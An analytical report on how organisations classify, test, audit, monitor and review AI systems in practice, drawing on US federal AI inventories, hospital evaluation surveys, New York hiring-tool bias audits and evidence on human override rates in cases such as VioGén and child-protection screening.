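Reports differ on how much the number of federal AI uses grew from 2024 to 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* puts the increase at 105 per cent, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69 per cent. Both calculations are correct, but they start from different 2024 totals. Government Executive used 1,757. According to the government technology news site FedScoop, the first list for 2024 had about 1,700 uses, and an updated version has 2,133. The Brookings rate matches the updated total, so it is the better comparison.

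Even 69 per cent overstates the growth in agencies' use of AI. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA's total rose from 18 to 425, which a spokeswoman attributed to changes in reporting. NASA had begun to include research and development it previously left out. Without NASA, the government-wide increase is about 51 per cent.

Agencies don't have to list other uses individually if they involve ordinary commercial AI products. Under *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from OMB, the White House budget office that also issued M-25-21, they need only certify each year that they use such products, though they must still list any high-impact use separately. This is a reasonable way to avoid thousands of entries for the same office software, but the certificate doesn't show how employees use it. An official told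 an industry conference that more than three-quarters of large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. One employee might use it to tidy up a newsletter and another to summarise a benefit claim, so the agency has to find out for itself whether any of these uses is high-impact.

### What makes a use high-impact

The test in M-25-21 is whether AI is "a principal basis" for a decision. This is narrower than the Biden administration's test, which covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced the outcome. The new examples also leave out some purposes that the old ones included, such as election integrity, as FedScoop reported.

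Brookings could match just over 1,000 AI uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024, most (175) received the high-impact label in 2025 and 32 did not. Another eight uses gained the label for the first time. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and some of the downgraded tools helped FBI field offices sort threats by urgency. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The government had just narrowed the definition, so the downgrades don't show that agencies were evading it.

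Agencies must presume that AI is high-impact when it is used for certain purposes, including medical diagnosis and hiring. An official can overturn the presumption by explaining in writing to the chief AI officer why the use doesn't meet the definition. Agencies did this for 110 uses in the 2025 inventory. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the definition's wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. Friedler thought it would be much easier to tell whether AI was part of a decision at all.

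Adding a human reviewer does not by itself exempt a use of AI from M-25-21, but what the reviewer does can affect whether the use counts as high-impact. In August 2026 OPM, the government's personnel office, issued *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. Under this guidance, an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the applicant's documents and justifies the decision from them. If officials merely ratify the output, the agency must treat the tool as high-impact.

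That distinction is sensible, and under it a four-second click would keep the benefits software in scope. But an agency has to classify a tool before it knows how staff will use it. If it predicts careful review, it no longer has to follow M-25-21's rules on training operators and monitoring the tool, which might have revealed that the review was careless. OPM does ask for other checks, such as testing samples for accuracy and recording a rationale that cites the application, but it is unclear whether agencies will carry them out.

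Independent review also requires staff. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reported that in October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. If an agency exempts a tool because people check its output, and those people then leave, the tool may become high-impact without any change to the software, and someone would have to notice and reclassify it.

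### The April 2026 deadline

FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies how they had met M-25-21's 3 April deadline for the minimum practices, and compared the answers with the inventories (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The responses varied widely.

| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reported the practices as complete | Labor, for one tool that removes personal information; Veterans Affairs, for 90 deployed uses |
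| Left some practices unfinished or undocumented | NASA, whose one high-impact use still lacked an independent review; State, which gave no information on appeals for two uses; the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Retired uses or moved them back to an earlier stage | Veterans Affairs, for four uses; State, for one former pilot |
| Removed the high-impact label | Energy, for two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory; the EPA, for a records management system |
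| Granted a waiver | Energy, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory |
| Published no updated inventory | Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation |

The deadline clearly had some effect. Labor said that it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short of the standards, and Veterans Affairs filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed uses. However, these fields show only that someone answered the questions about testing and monitoring, not how good the tests were. A NASA spokesperson said that the proper safeguards were in place, while the agency's inventory listed the monitoring plan as still in progress.

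The waiver is odd because Energy had labelled the Los Alamos tool not high-impact, so the tool shouldn't have needed one. Perhaps staff changed the label after granting the waiver, or perhaps they were unsure how the categories worked. Waivers were rare, and an agency that can remove the high-impact label has little reason to ask for a waiver, since it must go to the White House budget office within 30 days and the chief AI officer must renew it every year.

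The five departments without updated inventories may still have documented the practices by the deadline and been ready to report them, as M-25-21 required, without publishing the records online. This problem differs slightly from the one in New York. The rule plainly applied to Homeland Security, which was known to have high-impact uses, including Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and identify them by their faces. But the public couldn't see whether the department had followed it. The department had been partly shut down for more than 50 days, although agencies had had a year's notice.

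Brookings found similar gaps across the government, with more than 85 per cent of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory missing at least some of the required details about managing risk. An agency that left a field blank may have skipped the test, or may have done it without reporting it, so this figure measures reporting more reliably than safety.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) shows how an outside check can change what is known about an agency's AI use. The SBA published its first AI inventory only in March 2026. GAO (2026) reported that SBA officials could not work out why the agency had not published earlier ones. They cited poor documentation and staff turnover. According to ExecutiveGov, officials had believed from 2021 to 2023 that the agency had no AI uses to report.

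The inventory named no high-impact uses, but it omitted a pilot the SBA was running to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Bracken (2026) reported in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* that the agency's inspector general considered the pilot a high-impact use, while SBA managers disagreed even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The managers may have thought that a flag only starts an investigation and that a person decides what happens next. That would be a reasonable argument, but nobody had tested it because the SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses. The agency has since agreed to create such a process.

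### When it is right to take a system out of scope

Some of these reclassifications were probably correct. M-25-21 defines AI broadly and excludes no system for being too simple, but it also allows for AI to be part of a consequential process without being the principal basis for the result. A program that files records or helps staff write emails will often have no significant effect on anyone's rights or safety. Friedler's alternative, asking whether AI is part of the decision at all, is easier to apply but could cover the search box that a clerk uses to find a file.

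Covering too many systems takes time away from the riskiest ones, because the same few people often have to do all the assessments. Veterans Affairs reported 215 high-impact uses, nearly half of the government's total. They include a voice bot for its call centres and tools that assist with the results of breast examinations and colonoscopies. Assessing the voice bot leaves less time for the medical tools, where an error could be far more serious.

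The timing of a reclassification is weaker evidence of avoidance than it seems. An agency might remove a label just before a deadline to avoid work, but a deadline is also when many officials first examine a label that somebody applied cautiously a year earlier. The details of each product also matter. Of the two Oak Ridge products, Copilot for Microsoft 365 mostly helps people with documents, email and meetings, while Copilot Studio lets staff build their own AI assistants. A single label for all of Copilot Studio can't reflect the fact that an assistant that answers questions about the canteen needs far less scrutiny than one that screens job applicants.

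When an organisation treats a system as outside the rules, it matters whether it changed how people use the system or only how the system is classified. The New York employer that stopped using automated tools for local jobs changed its practice, as did any agency that switched a tool off. When only the classification changes, outsiders need a reason they can check, and M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary and justification of each such determination. An inspector could compare "Staff may use this tool to draft emails but not to assess claims" with the logs, but to check "the AI is not the principal basis", the inspector would have to find out how staff reach their decisions.

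## How systems are tested and documented before and during use

Once an organisation accepts that a rule covers its system, it still has to find out whether the system works. The best national evidence on how organisations do this comes from US hospitals, which report in a yearly survey whether they test their AI on their own patients. Like other organisations, hospitals produce or collect a document at each step, starting with the supplier's sales material and ending when someone switches the system off, but any of these documents can exist without having affected a decision.

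| Step | Who usually does it | Record it leaves | How it can fail to inform a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's claims | The developer | Test results and instructions for use | The buyer files them without asking whether its own patients resemble those in the test |
| Local evaluation | The hospital's data or IT staff | A test report | Staff run the test after the hospital has signed the contract, and nobody has set a pass mark |
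| Impact assessment | The department that wants the system, with legal or ethics staff | A form listing risks and safeguards | The department fills it in to justify a choice it has already made |
| Approval | A committee or senior executive | Minutes or a signature | Members approve a summary without seeing the test results |
| Monitoring | Clinical staff, IT staff or the supplier | A dashboard or regular report | Nobody has decided which result would require action |
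| Withdrawal | Whoever controls the software | A retirement notice | Nobody records the reason, so the next purchase repeats the mistake |

### Checking a supplier's claims

Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health record software, also supplies predictive models that run inside that software, including one that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported that this model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a common measure of accuracy, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

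Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and published the results in 2021. The model scored 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. About 88 per cent of the flagged stays were false alarms, and the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

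*Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a paper on evaluating medical AI, uses this case to argue that most prediction failures in healthcare come from differences between the patients a system is tested on and those it is used for. A system that does well at one hospital also may not do well at another. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, cite a systematic review that found marked variation in performance between hospitals.

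Local evaluation means testing a system on the data of the organisation that uses it. A hospital can start by running the model on past patients and comparing its scores with their outcomes. It can then hold a silent trial, in which the model scores current patients without showing staff the results. Both tests help the hospital choose an alert threshold, because a lower threshold catches more cases but also raises more false alarms.

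Outside testing can also lead a vendor to change its product. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model and now recommended training it on a hospital's own data before use.

### How many hospitals test their models

In January 2025, *Health Affairs* published one of the first national analyses, by Paige Nong and colleagues, based on answers that 2,425 hospitals gave in 2023. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, 65 per cent of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 per cent had evaluated their models for accuracy on their own data, and 44 per cent had evaluated them for bias.

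Federal analysts later reported that 82 per cent of users tested for accuracy in 2024 and 74 per cent tested for bias. More than half of the apparent 30-percentage-point rise in bias testing over a year comes from a change in what the researchers counted.

Hospitals answering the survey report whether they have evaluated all, most, some, few or none of their models, or don't know. The federal analysts' headline figures include every hospital that evaluated at least a few. Nong's figures are very close to the share of hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models in 2023, so her team seems to have used that stricter standard.

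| Analysis | Survey year | What counts as testing | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nong and colleagues | 2023 | Apparently all or most models | 61% | 44% |
| Federal analysts | 2023 | All or most models | 63% | 44% |
| Federal analysts | 2023 | At least a few models | 80% | 73% |
| Federal analysts | 2024 | All or most models | 71% | 57% |
| Federal analysts | 2024 | At least a few models | 82% | 74% |

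Testing for accuracy rose by 8 points and testing for bias by 13 on the stricter standard, but both barely changed on the looser one. This probably means that hospitals already testing some of their models began testing more of them, and that few hospitals began testing for the first time.

The results also depend on which hospitals are counted. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, also used the 2024 survey and the stricter standard, but found that 66 per cent of hospitals met it for accuracy and 53 per cent for bias. They counted 1,752 hospitals that used predictive models in any form, whereas the federal analysts counted 1,587 whose models were part of the records system. Without the survey's weights, both analyses imply that about 1,100 hospitals tested most of their models for accuracy. The extra 165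 hospitals added very few to that total, perhaps because a hospital that runs a model outside its main records system has invested less in the model.

Everson and colleagues also report that 47 per cent of users carried out all three kinds of check (accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch), while 33 per cent were counted as carrying out none. The second group would include a hospital that had done all three checks on only some of its models, because the researchers counted a check only if it covered most or all of them.

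In 2024, only about 3 per cent of hospitals reported no testing at all for accuracy and about 5 per cent reported none for bias, while 15 and 21 per cent respectively answered "don't know". The survey went to each hospital's chief executive, with a request that the person who knew most about the hospital's health technology answer it. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested the models for bias, the hospital has a problem, even if someone has tested them.

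Other writers sometimes misreport these numbers. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* describes all 2,425 hospitals as users of predictive models, but about a third of them did not use any. Of all the hospitals, including those non-users, about 40 per cent tested most of their models for accuracy in 2023 and 29 per cent tested most of them for bias.

Hospitals reported all these figures themselves, and only 58 per cent of hospitals responded in 2023 and 51 per cent in 2024. The figures also count hospitals rather than models, so a hospital with ten models could test nine scheduling tools, leave out the one that predicts sepsis, and correctly answer "most". The survey does not cover what happened after a bad result.

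### Which hospitals test less, and why the supplier matters

Independent hospitals test far less than hospitals that belong to a larger group. In 2024, 41 per cent of independent hospitals that used models had tested all or most of them for accuracy, compared with 76 per cent of those in a group. The gap had grown since 2023, when the figures were 44 and 66 per cent. Rural hospitals and critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, also tested less than others.

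The question's wording may explain part of this gap. The question, unchanged in the American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025), covers evaluation with data from "your hospital or health system". A rural hospital in a group can therefore answer yes because headquarters tested the model on patients in a distant city, while an independent hospital has to do the evaluation itself.

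Small hospitals also have too few cases to test a model well for bias, even when they are willing to. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients a year and 7 per cent develop sepsis, giving it 70 cases to test with. If a tenth of those 70 patients belong to a minority group, a single missed patient changes the model's detection rate for that group by about 14 percentage points. The hospital would have to combine its data with those of similar hospitals before it could assess bias with much confidence.

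Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to test their models if they were richer or had built the models themselves. Building and testing a model take much the same skills. Nearly four in five hospitals that used models had some from the company that supplied their records system, and 24 per cent used only that company's models. Nong said in McDill (2025), *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, that poorer hospitals buy "off the shelf" models that may suit a population very different from their own patients.

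A hospital in this position depends on one company for the model, the records the model reads and often the evidence that it works. It may have nobody who can extract the data for an independent test, and changing suppliers would mean replacing the software that every ward uses. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists other reasons Nong's team suggested for weak testing, including cost, the lack of a financial incentive, and a belief that testing isn't required. A federal rule issued in 2024 required developers of certified records software to give users information for evaluating AI tools, but a hospital needs an analyst to make much use of it.

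But dependence on the supplier can't be the whole explanation, because a hospital can rely heavily on its supplier and still check the supplier's work. In 2024, 80 per cent of hospitals using the market-leading records system had tested most of their models for accuracy, compared with 52 per cent of those using other systems. The market leader's customers may be larger and richer, or the supplier may give them better tools for testing.

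Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77 per cent of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, mostly to write notes from recordings of appointments. The share using generative AI within the records system slightly less than doubled, from 32 per cent in 2024 to 61 per cent in 2025. They describe the increase as more than double because they compare the 77 per cent with the 2024 figure, which covered only generative AI within the records system.

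They report no testing rates, so the national figures on testing still seem to stop at 2024, before most of this growth. The 2025 questionnaire did cover testing of generative AI, but it gave "usefulness of generated text" as its example of accuracy. A hospital could answer yes because its doctors said in a survey that they were satisfied, even though a useful note can still contain a symptom the patient never mentioned. Once published, the answers will need to be read with that in mind.

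### What a published bias audit can prove

The hospital surveys record that a test took place but not its results. The bias audits that New York employers publish under Local Law 144 include results, which outsiders can then evaluate.

The central figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 100 men and 120 women apply for a job, and the software selects 30 men and 24 women. The men's selection rate is 30 ÷ 100 = 0.30 and the women's is 24 ÷ 120 = 0.20, so the women's impact ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 0.67.

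Under a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule", US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. With numbers as small as these, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 9 per cent of the time even if the software treated men and women alike. The ratio also doesn't account for applicants' qualifications. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool without breaching that law.

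For *Auditing the Audits*, a paper for the 2025 FAccT conference on fairness in computing, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.80. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, either alone or combined with sex.

This seems to contradict the researchers who coined the term null compliance, but the two findings can describe much the same results. Those researchers found 386 ratios in 13 reports, and 96 per cent of them were above 0.80. That is about 30 ratios per report, so if 4 per cent are low, the average report contains about one low ratio. Half the audits can therefore contain a failure even though almost every ratio passes.

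Audits may use data pooled from several employers, and pooling can hide a disparity completely. In this invented example, two employers use the same tool:

| Data | Men selected | Women selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 30 of 100 (0.30) | 24 of 120 (0.20) | 0.67, for women |
| Employer B | 60 of 200 (0.30) | 66 of 200 (0.33) | 0.91, for men |
| Both together | 90 of 300 (0.30) | 90 of 320 (0.28) | 0.94, for women |

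Employer A could publish the pooled 0.94, and a woman deciding whether to apply would not see the 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data, if any, its audit used. They also found apparently identical results in audits of HireVue's hiring software posted by different companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer. Sharing an analysis may be legal, but readers could easily mistake one test for several.

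For tools that score applicants, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer might interview only the top 5 per cent. Two groups can have equal shares above the median and very different shares in the top 5 per cent, so the audit can miss a disparity in who gets interviewed.

The law allows audits to use "test data" when there is too little data from real applicants, and 16 per cent of the reports relied on it. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores tend to give every group a similar selection rate, whatever the software does.

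Missing information about applicants is a more common weakness. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the calculations left those people out. If Employer A had 40 applicants of unknown sex in addition to its 220, Gerchick and colleagues' method would assume that all 40 belonged to one group and leave the other group's rate unchanged. If all 40 were women whom the software rejected, the women's rate would be 24 ÷ 160 = 0.15 and their ratio 0.50. If all 40 were women whom it selected, the rate would be 64 ÷ 160 = 0.40, a third higher than the men's.

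With this method, 70 per cent of the published ratios could have been below 0.80, though the researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that applicants whose group was unknown had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28 per cent. An auditor could narrow the range by reporting how many of these applicants the software selected, but the law doesn't require this.

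Finally, readers see only the audits that employers chose to publish. If employers withhold the worst results, as auditors' accounts suggest some do, the published ratios are better on average than those of all audited tools. Some employers also posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which can remove the earlier results from public view. A good published ratio is therefore weak evidence that a tool is fair, while a bad one is more informative because an employer has little reason to invent it.

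### Whether impact assessments change decisions

An employer can ignore the result of an audit under Local Law 144. An impact assessment should be harder to ignore, because it is meant to inform the decision to use a system. It records the system's purpose, whom the system could harm, and what the organisation will do about that harm. The federal minimum practices include an impact assessment, and the GDPR requires a similar one for high-risk uses of personal data.

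Nobody seems to have counted how often these assessments stop or change a system, but there are well-documented cases in both directions.

Stanford Health Care, a hospital group in California, uses an assessment that combines an ethics review with estimates of a model's usefulness, cost and practicality. The usefulness estimate includes how many patients staff have time to help, because an accurate model can still fail if nobody is free to act on its predictions. Alison Callahan and colleagues described the first six assessments in 2024, when only two of the systems had moved on to planning and implementation. The assessments came early enough to influence whether a system went ahead, though a project may stall for unrelated reasons, and Stanford has far more expertise than most hospitals.

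A 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* described how the city of Amsterdam built a model, much like the one in the benefits office, to pick out welfare applications for closer scrutiny. Early tests showed that it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others, so the developers adjusted the training data. In a live pilot in 2023, the model was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women, and it was no better than caseworkers at choosing cases, so the city abandoned it. Had the city tested the adjusted model only on past data, it would probably have approved it.

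Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to select benefit claims for fraud checks. An internal assessment, reported by *The Guardian* in December 2024, found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department kept the model, partly because a person makes the final decision on each claim. Even if that person reviews the claim carefully, a claimant whom the model wrongly selects may wait longer for money.

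An assessment can also fail because the organisation lacks the facts it needs. South Wales Police completed a data protection impact assessment before using live facial recognition, which compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the assessment was legally deficient and that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, so the force could not fully examine the software, but the court did not accept this as an excuse.

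These cases can't show how common either result is. Journalists and courts mostly hear about systems that went ahead, and departments rarely announce that they dropped an idea after a bad assessment. But hospitals that publish accounts of their own assessments are likely to be proud of them. In the two cases where assessment seems to have made a difference, the organisation did not yet depend on the system and was prepared to lose the money it had spent.

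### Monitoring and switching a system off

A model that passes every test before launch can get worse as patients, treatments or record-keeping change. In 2024, 53 per cent of the hospitals that Everson and colleagues studied monitored most or all of their predictive models after launch. El Arab and colleagues examined 25 reviews of research on medical AI. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring but offered few agreed methods or thresholds for action, and little evidence from systems in everyday use. Hospitals may well be doing more than they publish, since routine monitoring reports seldom appear in journals.

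Monitoring a model in use is difficult because staff act on its predictions, which can change the outcomes used to judge it. Suppose a hospital's sepsis model flags a patient, a nurse responds, and early treatment prevents sepsis. The record then shows an alert and no sepsis, which looks like a false alarm, so the model appears less accurate when staff respond well. A hospital can partly correct for this by reviewing a sample of patients' notes by hand, but that takes clinicians' time.

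Testing can also overstate how many of the true cases a model finds. This will happen if a hospital counts a case as sepsis only when a doctor diagnoses it, and doctors look harder at the patients the model flags.

Monitoring can lead an organisation to withdraw a system, as happened with the sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospital. In spring 2020 the first wave of covid-19 changed the mix of patients in hospital, and the number of alerts surged. Across 24 US hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied, the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 per cent. Many of those patients were seriously ill, so the extra alerts weren't necessarily wrong. But nurses had to respond to them, and Michigan switched the alerts off in April.

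Samuel Finlayson and colleagues, who described the case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021, credited the hospital's AI governing committee with the decision. The number of alerts was an obvious warning sign, and the committee had the authority to act on it without waiting for proof that the model had become less accurate. Switching the model off was also easier because nurses could still watch for sepsis in the usual way. It would be much harder at a hospital that had cut staff because a model did part of their work.

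## What human reviewers do with AI recommendations in live use

A nurse can disregard a sepsis alert, and a benefits clerk can refuse to confirm a recommended rejection. Rules on human oversight depend on people overriding an AI system when it is wrong and accepting its output when it is right. Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, has argued that people often can't do this, and laboratory experiments on automation bias give his view some support. There is less evidence from real workplaces, and it is more mixed.

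The easiest thing to measure is the override rate, because an organisation can often take it straight from its logs.

### Where VioGén's 95 per cent comes from

One of the most quoted override rates comes from Spain. Since 2007, police in most of the country have used a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his current or former partner will attack her again. When a woman reports violence, an officer goes through a form with her and marks risk indicators, such as death threats or the use of a weapon, as present or absent. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five levels, from "not appreciated" (negligible) to "extreme". The level sets the minimum protection she gets. For example, police reassess a low-risk case every 60 days and an extreme one within 72 hours.

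Officers keep the automatic score in 95 per cent of cases, according to *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), an outside audit by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms. The audit attributes this figure, which Eticas did not measure itself, to a 2014 doctoral thesis by Zurita Bayona, whose data on the police forms end in December 2013. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) also attributes it to a 2014 study.

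Later writers have tended to omit the figure's date. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) took the figure from Eticas, though it mentioned that the audit relied on limited data. Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *The algorithmic state and the abdication of human judgement*, cites Eticas for the claim that police have changed only about 5 per cent of scores, and concludes that officers' discretion is marginal. A reader of that article could easily mistake the 2013 figure for a current one.

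*An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), The Star's reprint of a *New York Times* investigation, attributes a rate of about 95 per cent to Spanish officials, who may have made a new count or repeated the old number.

The system has changed a lot since 2013. Officers used to grade how strongly each indicator was present, but since 2015 they have only been able to mark it as present, absent or unknown. A 2019 version added a separate calculation of homicide risk, which can raise the score automatically. Spain's state secretariat for security issued another protocol in January 2025 (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025). In the figures Eticas reproduces, the share of active cases at medium risk or above rose from 6 per cent in 2015 to 13 per cent in 2021. If the software now gives more women a high score, officers may have less reason to raise it, so today's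 override rate could be quite different.

The 5 per cent override rate counts only increases, because under the rules Eticas describes, an officer can raise a score but never lower it. Officers therefore judged about one case in 20 to be more dangerous than its score indicated. The rate does not show how often they thought a score was too high.

Officers also make decisions before the software produces a score. If a frightened woman only hints at death threats, for example, an officer who takes the hint seriously can mark the threats as present. The software will then produce a higher score, which the officer will have no need to override. The log will show agreement, even though the officer's judgement determined the result.

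Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, a summary of the audit, infers from the 95 per cent agreement rate that police are leaving the decision to an algorithm. That may be true of many officers, but the rate can't establish it, because it would be the same if every officer in Spain disagreed with one score in 20. At one point the full audit also gives the figure as 95 per cent of officers instead of 95 per cent of cases, which is a different claim.

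The killings of women with low scores are more troubling. In a judicial review of 98 homicides, the *New York Times* found that VioGén had rated 55 of the women (56 per cent) as negligible or low risk. About 87 per cent of active cases had those ratings in 2021, so the scores seem to separate more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different years and stages of a case.

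According to Spain's Interior Ministry, about 14 per cent of the women rated as low risk later reported further harm. A group with a 14 per cent risk should contain about 14 such women in every 100, so the figure doesn't mean that 14 per cent of the low scores were mistakes. To judge the officers, a researcher would need to know whether they had reason to think a particular woman was in more danger than others with her score.

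### Why the rate cannot tell good review from bad

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and two reviewers each check all of them and override 50.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overridden | 50 | 50 |
| Errors corrected | 40 | 5 |
| Correct results spoiled | 10 | 45 |
| Errors left after review | 70 | 140 |

Without review, the AI's recommendations would contain 100 errors. Reviewers A and B each override 5 per cent of the recommendations. Reviewer A misses 60 of the errors and adds 10, which leaves 70. Reviewer B misses 95 and adds 45, which leaves 140.

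Reviewer B does exactly as well as someone who picks 50 files at random. One file in ten is wrong, so 50 random files would contain about five errors. A log that records only the number of overrides isn't enough to tell an expert from someone choosing at random.

The general formula is:

override rate = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Here *e* is the system's error rate, *h* is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of correct outputs the reviewer overturns. For Reviewer A, *h* is 40 ÷ 100 = 0.40 and *f* is 10 ÷ 900 ≈ 0.011, so the override rate is 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.011 ≈ 0.05. For Reviewer B, *h* and *f* are both 0.05, so the override rate is again 0.05. Even an office that knows the system's error rate can't work out both *h* and *f* from the override rate.

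What matters to the people affected is the error rate after review:

errors after review = *e* × (1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

A reviewer reduces the number of errors only if more than half of their overrides are right, which is harder to achieve when the system is more accurate. If the system is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. If it is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely.

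The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but they often aren't. A child-protection worker may reasonably order several unnecessary visits to find one child in danger. Most of this worker's overrides would count as errors, but children could still be safer.

The override rate limits how good a review can be. If reviewers override 5 per cent of recommendations and the system is wrong 20 per cent of the time, they catch at most a quarter of its errors. If the system is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, at least three in five overrides must be mistakes. A benefits clerk who confirms every recommendation catches no errors, so an inspector can tell from the override rate alone that the review is failing, provided the software makes some mistakes.

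An office could learn more by asking an experienced colleague to reassess some files without seeing the earlier result. The overridden files are the best place to start, because 40 of Reviewer A's 50 overrides would prove correct and only five of Reviewer B's. Reassessing confirmed files shows what a reviewer missed, but the office would need to check more of them. About 6 per cent of Reviewer A's 950 confirmed files contain errors, compared with 10 per cent of Reviewer B's, and a sample of 100 from each could easily fail to show the difference.

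### Child-protection workers and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers an unusually direct way to see whether reviewers catch errors. Staff on the county's child-abuse hotline decide which reports to investigate, and since 2016 software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. The fault sometimes made the software calculate its inputs wrongly and display a score that was too high or too low.

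In "A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop" (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores staff saw and the decisions they made. They report that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

The staff's *h* was higher than their *f*, so they did better than chance. The researchers could tell this without waiting to see what happened to the children, because they knew independently which scores the software had miscalculated. Staff were doing their ordinary work and had no reason to expect a test.

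The finding covers only one kind of error. Hotline staff can look up a family's history themselves, so they may notice when a score doesn't fit it. They would find it much harder to notice that correctly calculated scores were too low for a whole category of families, because each score would look consistent with the records.

### A trial in which review made children safer

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that people and an algorithm can improve decisions together. It reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in a Colorado county. Every weekday morning, teams of about five social workers decide which newly reported families to investigate. They have a few minutes for each family and investigate about 30 per cent.

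The trial covered 4,681 reports. Teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 for a randomly chosen set of families and worked without one for the rest. The score predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years, and it was based entirely on past child-welfare records that the workers could already read. Teams did not have to use the score, but they consulted it in at least 73 per cent of the decisions where it was available.

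Grimon and Mills then linked the families to hospital records from across the state. Children whose cases came with a score had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the comparison group. The teams investigated more of the children who were at risk of harm and fewer of those in better health, but did not investigate more families overall.

Surprisingly, they achieved this without investigating more of the high-scoring children. The score predicted how likely a child was to end up in foster care, but the team had to decide whether a visit would help. A visit may add little for a family with a long history that already gets all the help the county can offer, but it may help a family with a shorter history that has just taken in a violent partner. An inspector who counted every uninvestigated high score as an override would therefore have wrongly concluded that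 the team often ignored its tool.

The teams' notes fit this explanation. Teams seem to have talked more about who lived in the household and what had changed since earlier reports when they had the score. The benefits came mostly in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and left them more time to think about the new allegation.

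The researchers also estimate that the teams did better with the tool than the algorithm would have done alone, and that forcing teams to investigate every high-scoring case would not have helped. These estimates are weaker evidence than the trial, because for legal and practical reasons no group of families could have its cases decided by the algorithm alone. The trial also took place in one county, as part of a research programme whose leaders include the tool's main developer. But the researchers registered their plans in advance, and the hospital data came from outside the agency.

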